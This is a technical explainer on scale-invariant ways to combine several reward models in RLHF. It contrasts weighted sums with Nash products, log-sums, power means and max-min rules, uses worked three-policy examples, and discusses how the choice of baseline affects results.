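# Scale-invariant ways to combine several reward models: products of gains, sums of logarithms and max-min

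## Why scores from different reward models cannot simply be added

After training a chatbot's language model on text, developers usually adjust it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score higher. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, because it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

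The standard approach uses one reward model, but a growing body of work uses several. The models may reflect the preferences of different people. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) fits a separate reward model to each of several groups, and *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) does the same for each party to a collective decision. The models may also reflect different objectives. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the reward in many deployed systems as a blend of helpfulness, harmlessness, truthfulness, style and other criteria. In both cases the developer must use several scores to train one policy, and the simplest way is to add the scores.

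Scores from different reward models cannot simply be added because they have no common unit. A model whose scores run from −20 to 20 will dominate the sum over one whose scores run from −1 to 1, whatever the groups they represent want. Researchers have therefore considered multiplying the groups' gains over some starting point, adding the logarithms of those gains, or picking the policy under which the worst-off group does best. These rules differ in what they require and in which changes of unit leave their results unchanged. Each can also be read as a way of setting the weights in a sum.

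### From choices to scores

Most reward models for human preferences rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that a person picks y over another response y′ is then

P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A 1-point gap gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a 3-point gap gives it a 95% chance. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is logistic regression on differences between scores. The reward model is often a pretrained language model whose output layer the developers have replaced with one that produces a single number.

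The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5, or 500, to the score of every response to a prompt leaves each predicted choice unchanged, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Fitting the model therefore doesn't determine where zero lies, so a score of 4 can be judged good or bad only by comparing it with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

Scores from public reward models can look arbitrary. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran eight of these models on expert-written abstracts from eight academic fields and warned that the models were "not trained to predict scores on the same scale". One of them, ArmoRM, averaged close to zero in every field because it has a layer that reweights its outputs. To compare the models, Song and colleagues divided the largest difference between two fields by each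 model's mean score. The results ranged from about 10% to 263%, except for one model at −112%, whose mean must have been negative because a largest difference cannot be. These percentages depend on each model's zero point, which fitting to pairwise choices does not determine.

### What the spread of the scores measures

Unlike shifting the scores, stretching them changes the predictions. Doubling every score turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2 and raises the predicted probability from 73% to 88%, which no longer matches the data. Fitting the model to the data therefore determines the spread of the scores, but that spread measures how consistently people chose.

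The Bradley–Terry formula can be derived by supposing that a person perceives the value of each response with some random error and picks whichever seems better. The choice then depends only on the size of the value gap relative to the size of the error. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry as the special case in which the scale of the error equals 1, so the unit of a fitted score is the noise in the choices behind it. Goldberger and Rudi (2026) point out in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* that, in a closely related model, multiplying all values by a positive constant and dividing the evaluators' precision by the same constant leaves the probability of every choice unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine both the scale of the values and the precision, and the analyst has to fix one by convention.

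A reward model fitted to one group's comparisons measures reward in units of that group's noise. This is harmless with a single group, but with two groups the units can differ. If groups A and B value two responses identically, but B's members read in a hurry and make errors twice as large, the fitted gap between the two rewards will be half as large for B as for A. In a plain sum, B will then count for half as much on that pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that even within one pool of annotators, the usual interpretation of the Bradley-Terry formula requires noise of the same scale for everyone.

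Some people's choices can be much noisier than others'. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, trying to pick the one nearer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gap between the options was known. The slope relating that gap to people's choices ranged from 0.45 for the least sensitive participant to 2.70 for the most sensitive. If choices follow logistic curves with those slopes, the first person would answer correctly about 61% of the time at the smallest gap in the experiment, and the second 94%. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person separately would give scores six times as far apart for the second person as for the first, even for the same bars. The task was perceptual, so it gives no estimate of how much annotators of chatbot responses differ. It does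 show how differences in sensitivity change the scale of fitted scores when the true gap is known, which it never is in preference data. More labels would not solve the problem, because in Xing's model repeated choices reveal only the product of a person's attention and the gap in value.

Noise aside, how consistently people prefer one response to another need not reflect how much the difference matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two pairs of responses. In the first, the responses are identical except that one has an obvious spelling error. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better response in both pairs, so the fitted reward gaps are about equal.

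Whitfill and Slocum then asked five labelers how much they would pay for the better response, across more than 25,000 pairs. A model they trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices. Some of that advantage was expected, because only the first model was trained on the kind of label it had to predict. But the amounts should have improved predictions much less if choice frequencies already reflected the strength of preference.

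People tend to choose more consistently and faster when they care more, so the spread of scores may be a rough proxy for strength of preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times and agreement between annotators to infer this strength, which a choice alone does not convey. But some people are quicker than others, so the method ranks response times only within similar sets of comparisons, such as those from one annotator. This helps to order one person's preferences by strength, but it doesn't provide a unit for comparing two people.

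The details of training also affect the spread of the scores. If a group's recorded choices never conflict, the likelihood keeps rising as the gaps between scores grow, so no finite spread fits best. The spread then depends on when training stops or on some other restraint. Real datasets can come close to this case because most contain only one comparison for any given pair of responses. Lambert (2025) reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers most commonly make one pass over the data, to avoid overfitting. Two teams that stop at different points could get scores with different spreads from the same choices.

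### Pooling the choices does not avoid the problem

Fitting one reward model to everyone's pooled choices gives a single unit, but it also combines the groups in a way nobody chose. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) works through a small case. Suppose 70% of people mildly prefer an option to the alternative, by 1 point, while 30% strongly object to it, say by 10 points. The average is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so people are worse off with the option on average. But the majority picks it 73% of the time and the minority almost never does, so people choose it 51% of the time overall and the pooled model gives it a positive score. A stronger objection from the minority would hardly change this, because they already reject the option nearly every time.

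For linear scores and normally distributed data, Aouad and colleagues show that the pooled fit averages people's preferences, giving more weight to people whose choices are more variable. Calling this a distortion requires a correct average for comparison, and they define theirs by assuming that everyone has the same amount of noise. The −2.3 also depends on this assumption.

### Rewards whose units a designer picks

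Some rewards do not come from pairwise choices. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which developers train on labels of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, and process reward models, whose labels for each step of the reasoning are typically −1, 0 or 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a length penalty and separate scores for helpfulness, safety and accuracy among the common remedies for reward models that favour long responses. Someone has to decide how many points to deduct for a hundred extra words. Ratings pose another difficulty because, as Whitfill and Slocum observe, a response rated 1 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times worse than one rated 5.

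Suppose a developer adds a 0-or-1 check on a mathematical answer to a Bradley–Terry score for style. A correct answer is then worth 1 point, the same as a change in wording that 73 people in 100 prefer. This equality results from the designer's choice of 0 and 1 as labels and from the logistic formula in the Bradley–Terry model, and nobody decided that the two should matter equally.

Unlike other reward units, a dollar has a meaning outside the training run, but Whitfill and Slocum still divide each labeler's dollar figures by that labeler's own standard deviation before combining them. This keeps a labeler who names large sums from dominating, but it also discards whatever those sums might have conveyed about how much that person cared.

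### Training a policy on the score

Once a reward model exists, the developer trains the policy to raise its average score, subject to a restraint. The restraint is necessary because a policy that chases a flawed score without limit will find its flaws. The usual objective, in the form that Liu and colleagues give, is to choose the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model before reward training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for a response to π_ref's, averaged over the responses that π produces. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement, and the whole second term is the KL penalty.

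*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the exact solution to this problem, in which the best policy assigns each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). For two responses to the same prompt, training therefore multiplies the reference policy's odds by e^(score gap/β). With β = 0.5, a gap of 1 point multiplies the odds by about 7.4 and a gap of 2 points by about 55.

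A constant added to every score for a prompt cancels out of these odds, so it doesn't matter for training that the fit leaves the zero point undetermined. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states this as a lemma. Multiplying every score by 2 does change the policy at a given β, but doubling β as well undoes the change. Rescaling the scores therefore leaves the same family of policies reachable by varying β. Aouad and colleagues rely on this when they learn people's average preferences only up to a positive multiple.

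With two reward models in the sum, the exponent becomes (r_A + r_B)/β. If r_B alone doubles, no value of β restores the old policy, because β divides both scores. A developer can therefore tune β to correct for the overall size of the rewards, but not for their size relative to each other.

### The weighted sum and the three-policy example

The natural repair is to multiply each score by a fixed weight before adding:

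w_A · r_A + w_B · r_B.

The weighted sum, or linear scalarization, has a respectable justification. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) bases it on a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If a society's preferences over risky prospects obey the axioms of expected utility, and the society is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its preferences must take the form of a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem does not specify the weights or the units of the utilities.

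To see how these two gaps are related, we can hold the set of available policies fixed and describe each policy by the average score it gives each group. Fixing the set loses little because, as Whitfill and Slocum note, a KL penalty is equivalent to a limit on how far the policy may move.

- A common rescaling multiplies all groups' scores by the same positive constant.
- A separate rescaling multiplies each group's scores by a positive constant of its own.
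- A separate shift adds to each group's scores a constant of its own.
- A rule is scale-invariant if no separate rescaling ever changes the policy it picks.

The next example has two groups, A and B, and three policies, X, Y and Z. We measure each group's gain from a baseline score, which is 0 for both groups. The table shows the gains, their sum, and the sum after multiplying B's scores by 10.

| Policy | A's gain | B's gain | Sum | Sum with B's scores × 10 |
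|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 11 | 20 |
| Y | 6 | 4 | 10 | 46 |
| Z | 2 | 6 | 8 | 62 |

X has the highest plain sum before the change, and Z has the highest after it, even though X's supporters in group A like Z least. Nobody's preferences differ between the two columns. Group B still ranks Z above Y and Y above X, and the difference between its scores for X and Y is still one and a half times the difference between its scores for Y and Z.

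Shifting each model's scores by a separate constant does not change the ranking of the policies. Adding 100 to all of B's scores makes the sums 111, 110 and 108, so X still wins by the same margin. A shift adds the same amount to every policy's total, even when the constant varies from prompt to prompt, because the mix of prompts does not depend on the policy. The arbitrary zero of a Bradley–Terry score therefore does not affect the ranking by weighted sum. Rescaling both models' scores by the same positive factor also preserves the ranking, because it multiplies all three totals by that factor.

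Separate rescaling is what the weighted sum cannot withstand. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so let A's weight be 1 and B's be λ. The totals are then 10 + λ for X, 6 + 4λ for Y and 2 + 6λ for Z. X wins when λ is below 4/3, Y wins between 4/3 and 2, and Z wins above 2. Multiplying B's scores by 10 with equal weights has exactly the effect of leaving the scores alone and setting λ to 10. Conversely, a developer who knows about the factor of 10 can cancel it by dividing B's weight by 10. (A product of the two gains needs no such correction, because the factor multiplies all three products alike.)

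Choosing the weights and choosing a normalization are therefore the same decision. "Equal weights" has no meaning until someone fixes the units, and after that, changing the normalization is equivalent to changing λ. For example, dividing each group's scores by their range before adding them sets λ to 8/5 and picks Y. A developer who adds raw scores also chooses a λ implicitly.

If the size of people's reported preferences affects the sum, participants may also notice that they can gain influence by exaggerating. One of the voting schemes that Wojtowicz and colleagues prove safe against misreporting removes this incentive by counting only which of two responses each person favours, not how strongly.

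An example from Zhong and colleagues shows that a small rescaling can change which option wins. One party scores three options 1, ½ and 0, and the other scores them 0, ½ and 1, so every option has a sum of 1. Raising the second party's scores by 1% makes its favourite win, while lowering them by 1% makes the first party's favourite win. The middle option, which gives each party half its maximum score, never wins outright, however the two parties' scores are weighted.

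The developer also cannot count on correcting the weights after training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* considers a policy trained on one set of weights and then judged by another. When the two sets favour different responses and the KL penalty is weak enough, the policy does strictly worse under the new weights than a system that uses those weights to select its responses.

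## The product of gains over a baseline

A weighted sum needs a λ, and the right λ depends on units that nobody chose. Multiplying the groups' gains removes that dependence. Write g_i(π) for group i's gain under policy π, meaning its average score under π minus its baseline score. The Nash product, which takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, is

N(π) = g_1(π) · g_2(π) · … · g_n(π).

The rule picks the policy with the largest product of gains among those that leave every group above its baseline. Without that restriction, two losses could multiply to a large positive number.

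Multiplying group B's scores by a positive constant c also multiplies B's baseline by c, because the baseline is itself a score. B's gain becomes c · g_B(π) and the product becomes c · N(π) for every policy, so the same policy still has the largest product. *FairFRESH* (2026), a system that recommends food to households whose members have different tastes, relies on this property. The three-policy example works out as follows.

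| Policy | A's gain | B's gain | Product | Product with B's scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Y | 6 | 4 | 24 | 240 |
| Z | 2 | 6 | 12 | 120 |

Y has the largest product in both columns, whereas the option with the largest plain sum changed from X to Z. The rule still needs a baseline for each group, and a different baseline can change the choice. If B's baseline were 10 points lower, the products would be 110, 84 and 32, and X would win.

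### Nash's theorem

Other rules, such as always picking A's favourite policy, are also unaffected by separate rescaling. The usual argument for the product comes from a theorem about bargaining. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) considered two people who can cooperate in more than one way and asked how much each should expect to gain. He measured their satisfaction with the utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had derived from people's choices between gambles. Those choices determine a person's utility u only up to a change of unit and zero, so au + b describes the same person equally well for any positive a. Nash fixed the zero by assigning the value 0 to the outcome in which the two fail to cooperate, but the unit remained arbitrary.

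He then required four things of a solution:

- Invariance: changing either person's unit or zero (a positive affine change) does not change the agreement. Nash built this into his description of utility, and later authors list it as an axiom.
- Efficiency: the two never settle on an outcome if another one is better for both.
- Symmetry: if the available pairs of gains stay the same when the two people swap places, both gain equally.
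- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the agreement reached from a large set of options is still available in a smaller set, it remains the agreement there.

Nash also assumed that the set of available gains is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. He justified this by letting the bargainers agree on a lottery. A 50–50 lottery between two outcomes gives each person the average of their own utilities for those outcomes, and the fair bargain may itself be a lottery over who gains.

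The proof that only the product meets these requirements starts with the available point that has the largest product of gains. Invariance lets us choose units that place this point at (1, 1). In these units, no available point has gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a small step from (1, 1) towards it would raise the product above 1, because near (1, 1) the product changes by almost as much as the sum. Convexity makes the points along the way available, so (1, 1) would not have the largest product, which is a contradiction.

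The whole set therefore lies on or below the line where the two gains add up to 2. A large enough square, symmetrical between the two people and with one side on that line, encloses the set. If every point in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would leave (1, 1) as the only possible agreement. The actual set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), so by the independence condition (1, 1) is the agreement there too. Converting back to the original units gives the point with the largest product of gains.

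Nash illustrated the result with Bill and Jack, who can barter small goods but have no money. In the agreement with the largest product of gains, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5. Maximizing the sum of the gains instead would let Bill keep the ball, because 14 + 4 is more than 12 + 5. If we multiply all of Jack's numbers by 10, maximizing the product still gives the same swap. Maximizing the sum now gives Jack all five of Bill's goods and Bill at most the pen, which leaves Bill worse off than with no trade.

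The convexity assumption suits language models fairly well, because a policy already chooses its responses at random. Averaging two policies' probabilities gives a third policy, which gives each group the average of its expected scores under the first two. If both policies are within a limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy, their average is too. No mixture of X, Y and Z has a product above 24, so Y remains the choice when mixing is allowed. Some analyses rule out mixtures. Zhong and colleagues, for example, consider only policies that always give the same response to a given prompt.

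Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the most disputable of the four conditions. Nash argued that two people who consider a bargain fair should be willing to agree to ignore some of the others. But the condition also means that the opportunities a group gives up don't affect the choice. If X is removed from the example, the most that A could have gained falls from 10 to 6, but Y still has the largest product. Someone who thinks A had a stronger claim when X was available will prefer a rule that depends on each group's best possible outcome, such as the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

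In his theorem, Nash assumed highly rational bargainers of equal skill who know each other's tastes, and the symmetry condition expresses that equal skill. Groups whose preferences go into reward models do not bargain, so a developer who uses the product to choose a policy has to defend the theorem's conditions as requirements of fairness.

### A ranking for a whole society

In *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, Nakamura and Kaneko (1979) took the product from bargaining and used it to rank all the options open to a society of any size. They assumed an "origin", an option that is among the worst for everyone, and measured each person's gain from it instead of from the outcome of a failure to cooperate. They stated several criteria that a reasonable ranking should meet and proved that the product meets them.

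Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this approach to policies trained on several reward functions. They measure each group's value from zero, with rewards between 0 and 1, and impose four axioms on any score for a policy. A policy that is better for some group and worse for none must score higher. The names of the groups must not matter. The score must be continuous, meaning that some blend of a better and a worse policy matches any policy ranked between them. Finally, the ranking of two policies may depend only on the ratio, for each group, of its value under one to its value under the other. Mandal and Gan prove that, when every state offers at least four actions, only the product of the groups' expected values (or an increasing function of it) satisfies all four axioms. The minimum of the groups' values fails the first and last axioms.

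The axiom about ratios does most of the work. Moving from X to Y multiplies A's gain by 0.6 and B's by 4. Multiplying B's scores by 10 changes neither number, so any rule that looks only at these ratios is automatically scale-invariant. The theorem is therefore not an independent argument for scale invariance. It is more useful to someone who already believes that the units carry no information, because it shows that treating the groups alike then leaves little choice except the product. (Here 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, which is above 1, so the move is an improvement.)

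### Logarithms and proportional fairness

Taking the logarithm of the Nash product turns it into a sum, the log-sum:

log N(π) = log g_1(π) + log g_2(π) + … + log g_n(π).

The logarithm always increases with its argument, so the policy with the largest product also has the largest sum of logarithms. With natural logarithms, the totals in the example are 2.30 for X, 3.18 for Y and 2.48 for Z. Changing the unit of one model's scores adds the same constant to every policy's total, so the ranking stays the same. For example, multiplying B's scores by 10 adds log 10, or about 2.30, to all three totals.

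In a log-sum, going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 2 counts as much as going from 4 to 8. This emphasis on proportional changes gave the rule another name, proportional fairness, in telecommunications, where engineers used it to divide capacity among users. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) give the formal condition in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*. A policy π* is proportionally fair if, for every other available policy π,

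Σ_i (g_i(π) − g_i(π*)) / g_i(π*) ≤ 0.

Each term is the percentage change in one group's gain, so the condition requires that these percentages never sum to more than zero for any switch away from π*. Switching from Y to X raises A's gain by 67% and cuts B's by 75%, for a total of −8%. Switching from Y to Z cuts A's gain by 67% and raises B's by 50%, for a total of −17%. X does not meet the condition, because switching from X to Y cuts A's gain by 40% and raises B's by 300%, for a total of 260%.

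The condition comes from differentiating the log-sum. If we mix a small share t of π into π*, group i's gain changes by t · (g_i(π) − g_i(π*)). Since the slope of log g is 1/g, the log-sum changes by about t times the left-hand side of the condition. If π* has the largest log-sum, the left-hand side therefore cannot be positive. The converse also holds because the log-sum is concave and the set of policies is convex, so a policy that no small mixture can improve has the largest log-sum.

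The same inequality gives each group a guarantee. With n groups, it is equivalent to the ratios g_i(π)/g_i(π*) adding up to at most n. If π leaves no group below its baseline, none of the ratios is negative, so none can exceed n. Each group's gain under π* is therefore at least 1/n of its gain under π. Mandal and Gan prove this for the case where π is the policy that does best for the worst-off group, and show that no better fraction is possible in general. The argument also applies when π is a group's own favourite policy, provided that it leaves no group below its baseline. In the example, A is guaranteed at least half of 10 and gets 6, while B is guaranteed at least half of 6 and gets 4. The guarantee is meaningful with two groups but much weaker with a hundred, when it falls to 1%.

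### The weights hidden in the product

The factor 1/g_i in this calculation is group i's implicit weight. For small changes around a policy π, the log-sum behaves like a weighted sum in which group i's weight is 1/g_i(π), so groups that have gained less get more weight.

At Y the implicit weights are 1/6 for A and 1/4 for B. An ordinary weighted sum with these weights gives

- X: 10/6 + 1/4 ≈ 1.92
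- Y: 6/6 + 4/4 = 2.00
- Z: 2/6 + 6/4 ≈ 1.83

and so it picks Y too. The corresponding λ, the ratio of B's weight to A's, is 3/2, which lies in the range from 4/3 to 2 where Y wins the weighted sum. If B's scores grow by a factor of 10, B's gain at Y becomes 40 and its implicit weight falls to 1/40, which cancels the change. Nash's proof used the same weights: dividing A's gains by 6 and B's by 4 is the change of units that moves Y to (1, 1).

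Many values of λ lead to Y, so being the best policy for some weighted sum is not enough to single out the Nash solution. *FairFRESH* proves that, on a convex set, a point with positive gains is the Nash solution exactly when some set of weights makes it the best point for the weighted sum and also makes all the weighted gains equal there. At Y both weighted gains are 1. In these units, Y maximizes both the sum and the product of the gains. It is also the best policy for the worst-off group, because raising the minimum above 1 would require raising both gains, and their sum is already as large as it can be.

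A developer cannot know these weights in advance, because they depend on the policy that the rule selects. At X the implicit weights are 1/10 and 1, so λ is 10 and moving towards B increases the weighted sum. At Z they are 1/2 and 1/6, so λ is 1/3 and moving towards A increases it. The policy that maximises the product also maximises the weighted sum computed with its own implicit weights.

This reading depends on convexity. Suppose a developer has to choose between two finished models, one giving the groups gains of 4 and 4 and the other gains of 1 and 15. The first has the higher product, 16 to 15. The implicit weights at the first model are 1/4 and 1/4, but with those weights the second has the higher weighted sum, 4 to 2. Sending each user at random to one of the two models would make mixtures available again, and the best mixture would have a product of nearly 24, higher than either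 model alone.

### Exponents for unequal groups

The symmetry condition treats all groups alike, which may be wrong if one group has a million members and another has a thousand. Dropping it allows each gain to have an exponent p_i:

g_1(π)^p_1 · g_2(π)^p_2 · … · g_n(π)^p_n.

Raising each group's gain g_i(π) to the power p_i changes the log-sum to Σ_i p_i · log g_i(π) and group i's implicit weight to p_i/g_i(π). The rule is still scale-invariant, because multiplying group i's scores by c multiplies every policy's product by the same factor, c^p_i.

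Shamsian, Navon and colleagues (2023) credit this generalization to a 1977 paper by Ehud Kalai and use it in *Auxiliary Learning as an Asymmetric Bargaining Game*. They train a neural network on a main task and auxiliary tasks that are supposed to help, and treat each update of the network as a bargain among the tasks. Only the main task matters in the end, so treating the tasks equally makes little sense. Their method therefore adjusts the exponents during training to reduce the main task's error on held-out data.

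Unlike the weights in a sum, exponents keep their meaning when the units change. If B's exponent is twice A's, a small percentage drop in B's gain cancels a percentage rise twice as large in A's gain. In the example, an exponent of 2 for A and 1 for B gives products of 100 for X, 144 for Y and 24 for Z, so Y still wins. If A's exponent is 3 instead, the products are 1,000, 864 and 48, and X wins.

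When reward models represent groups, the number of members in each group is a natural choice of exponent. The economist Moulin gives an example in *Cardinal Welfarism* in which people share a room and a radio, each person likes exactly one station, and a manager can divide the time between stations. Suppose that seven people like a jazz station, three like a news station, and each gets 1 unit of enjoyment per hour from their own station only. The sum of enjoyment is largest if the radio plays jazz all the time. Maximizing the lowest enjoyment gives each station half the time. Maximizing the product gives jazz 70% and news 30%, because the number of fans of each station becomes the exponent on its share of the time.

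If the three news listeners report 10 units per hour instead of 1, maximizing the sum gives news all the time, since news now yields 30 units per hour in total and jazz yields 7. The max-min rule, which makes the smallest gain as large as possible, gives jazz about 91% of the time, because the news listeners now need little news to match the jazz listeners' gain. The product still gives jazz 70% of the time and news 30%. Moulin sees this as a big advantage where utility measures subjective taste, because people can gain by exaggerating their utility under the sum and by understating it under the max-min rule. Neither helps under the product, although people can still gain by persuading the manager that their baseline is higher than it is.

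Moulin also describes cases where dividing in proportion to numbers seems wrong. If five boats are sinking and a rescuer can help only one, hardly anyone would draw lots weighted by the number of passengers. The rescuer should go to the fullest boat, which also maximizes the sum. Everyone's utility has the same meaning here, so a rule that ignores units leaves out relevant information. Equal time is also more appealing if each station carries the only news from some listeners' home town.

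Leaving out exponents is also a choice, because it gives every group equal weight regardless of size. Zhong and colleagues, who weight each party equally, describe this as a normative choice. If a developer splits group B into three subgroups with identical preferences and gives each its own factor, the products become 10 for X, 384 for Y and 432 for Z. Z then wins, although nobody's preferences have changed. Exponents proportional to the number of members prevent this, since the three subgroups' exponents add up to the original group's exponent.

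### Between the average and the minimum

The sum, the product and the minimum belong to one family, the power means. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, define it for positive gains as

M_p = ((g_1^p + g_2^p + … + g_n^p) / n)^(1/p),

where p is now a single number that applies to all the groups and can be at most 1. At p = 1 this is the average, which ranks policies as the sum does. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the Nash product. As p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest gain. Lower values of p give more attention to those who have least. Economists also call this the isoelastic family.

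Moulin derives the family from a few requirements. If people who are equally well off under two options should not affect the choice between them, and the ranking is continuous, then the ranking must compare sums of some function of each person's utility. If multiplying everyone's utility by the same constant must not change the ranking, that function has to be a power or a logarithm. If moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without leaving a larger gap in the other direction, must never make an option rank lower, then p cannot exceed 1.

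All the power means therefore withstand common rescaling. They respond differently to separate rescaling, as the example shows.

| Rule | p | Choice | With B's scores × 10 | With B's scores × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | X | Z | Z |
| Geometric mean (Nash product) | 0 | Y | Y | Y |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | Y | Y | X |
| Minimum | −∞ | Y | X | X |

This is because multiplying B's scores by c turns g_B^p into c^p · g_B^p, which has the same effect as giving B's term a weight of c^p. This weight is c for the average, so larger scores give B more influence, and 1/c for the harmonic mean, so they give it less. The weight equals 1 for every c only when p = 0. In the example, the harmonic mean's outcome stays the same when B's scores are multiplied by 10, but changes when they are multiplied by 20.

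Moulin notes that the sum is the only one of these rules that ranks outcomes the same way when each person's zero shifts separately, while only the product does so when each person's unit changes separately. Subtracting a baseline makes the product unaffected by shifts of zero too, because the baseline shifts with the scores and the gain stays the same. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests language models on games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, subtracts each player's lowest payoff in the game. All payoffs in that benchmark lie between −10 and 10, and the sum, the product and the minimum largely agree on the best outcome. They differ in Chicken, where the sum often ties mutual cooperation with an outcome in which one player gives way, while the other two rules select only mutual cooperation.

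### Two meanings of scale invariance

Papers on combining rewards often list "scale invariance" or "scale independence" among their axioms, but in many of them the term covers only multiplying every reward by the same constant. Kim and colleagues describe the power means as the only welfare functions that satisfy a set of axioms including "independence of scale". *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) likewise lists scale invariance as a property of the whole family. That family includes the average and the minimum, whose rankings can change when each reward is multiplied by a different constant, so neither paper can mean separate rescaling. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) explicitly uses one constant for all the rewards. Zhong and colleagues state the stronger property, with a separate constant for each party,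 and attribute it to the product alone.

*Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) gives scale invariance as a reason for choosing the product, on the grounds that it prevents bias from units of measurement. But it defines scale invariance only for multiplying all utilities by the same constant. The sum and the minimum have that property too, so it is no reason to prefer the product, and it doesn't prevent bias when two reward models use different units. The product does prevent this bias, because its ranking of the options stays the same even when each utility is multiplied by a different positive constant.

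A reward model's scores can have an arbitrary zero point as well as an arbitrary unit, and scale invariance deals only with the unit. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) proposes combining a language model's rewards by their geometric mean, citing scale invariance and the work of Nakamura and Kaneko. The formula multiplies the rewards themselves, without subtracting a baseline. Bradley–Terry scores can be negative and their zero point is arbitrary, so adding a constant to them can change how the product ranks responses, although changing their unit does not.

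## Choosing the baseline

The Nash product removes the need to choose a unit for each reward model, but someone still has to choose a baseline. In the three-policy example, lowering A's baseline by 10 points raises A's gains to 20 under X, 16 under Y and 12 under Z. B's gains stay at 1, 4 and 6, so the products become 20, 64 and 72, and the choice changes from Y to Z. The lower baseline therefore hurts group A, which likes Z least.

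This happens because A's implicit weight at Y falls from 1/6 to 1/16 while B's stays at 1/4. λ, B's weight relative to A's, therefore rises from 1.5 to 4, a value at which a weighted sum picks Z. A higher baseline has the opposite effect. Y remains the choice if A's baseline falls by less than 6 points or rises by less than about 4.7. For B, the limits are 3.5 points down and 3 points up.

Lowering both baselines together can also change the ranking. If both fall by D points, each policy's product becomes D² + D × (sum of gains) + (original product). When D is large, the middle term decides the ranking, and the Nash product behaves like a plain sum. With D = 20, the products are 630, 624 and 572, so X wins, as it does under the plain sum. If B's scores then grow tenfold while the 20 points stay fixed, the products become 900, 1,560 and 1,760, and Z wins, as it did under the plain sum after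 the same change.

This affects the published method of Zhong and colleagues, who add the same constant, C₀, to every party's reward, large enough to keep every policy's average score positive. C₀ cancels out of every Bradley–Terry comparison, so it can't be chosen from preference data. They note that different values may lead to different policies. By the arithmetic above, if C₀ is large compared with the spread of the scores, their Nash objective is close to a plain average. Rescaling each party's reward separately leaves the product's ranking of policies unchanged only if C₀ is rescaled too.

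### Baselines that move with the scores

Shifting or rescaling a reward model's scores does not change which option maximizes the product of gains, provided the baseline shifts and rescales with them, as a particular policy's expected score does. Suppose instead that the baseline is a fixed number, and that retraining the reward model turns every score s into c·s + k, with c positive. If the baseline is 0, the gain changes from s to c·s + k, and the shift k can change the choice. If the baseline is some other number b, rescaling alone can change the choice, because c·s − b is not a constant multiple of s − b unless c is 1.

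*A Truthful Cardinal Mechanism for One-Sided Matching* (2019) studies how to assign items to people and uses a baseline that changes with the scores. It measures each person's gain from a uniformly random assignment, which gives everyone the average of their own values for the items. The paper notes that shifting or rescaling one person's values then doesn't change the Nash solution. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) proves the rescaling result as a lemma and notes that two people are enough to exploit a mechanism that depends on the raw size of their reports.

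The reference policy is a better baseline for a language model than an average over all possible strings of text, almost all of which are gibberish. The reference policy puts most of its probability on plausible responses.

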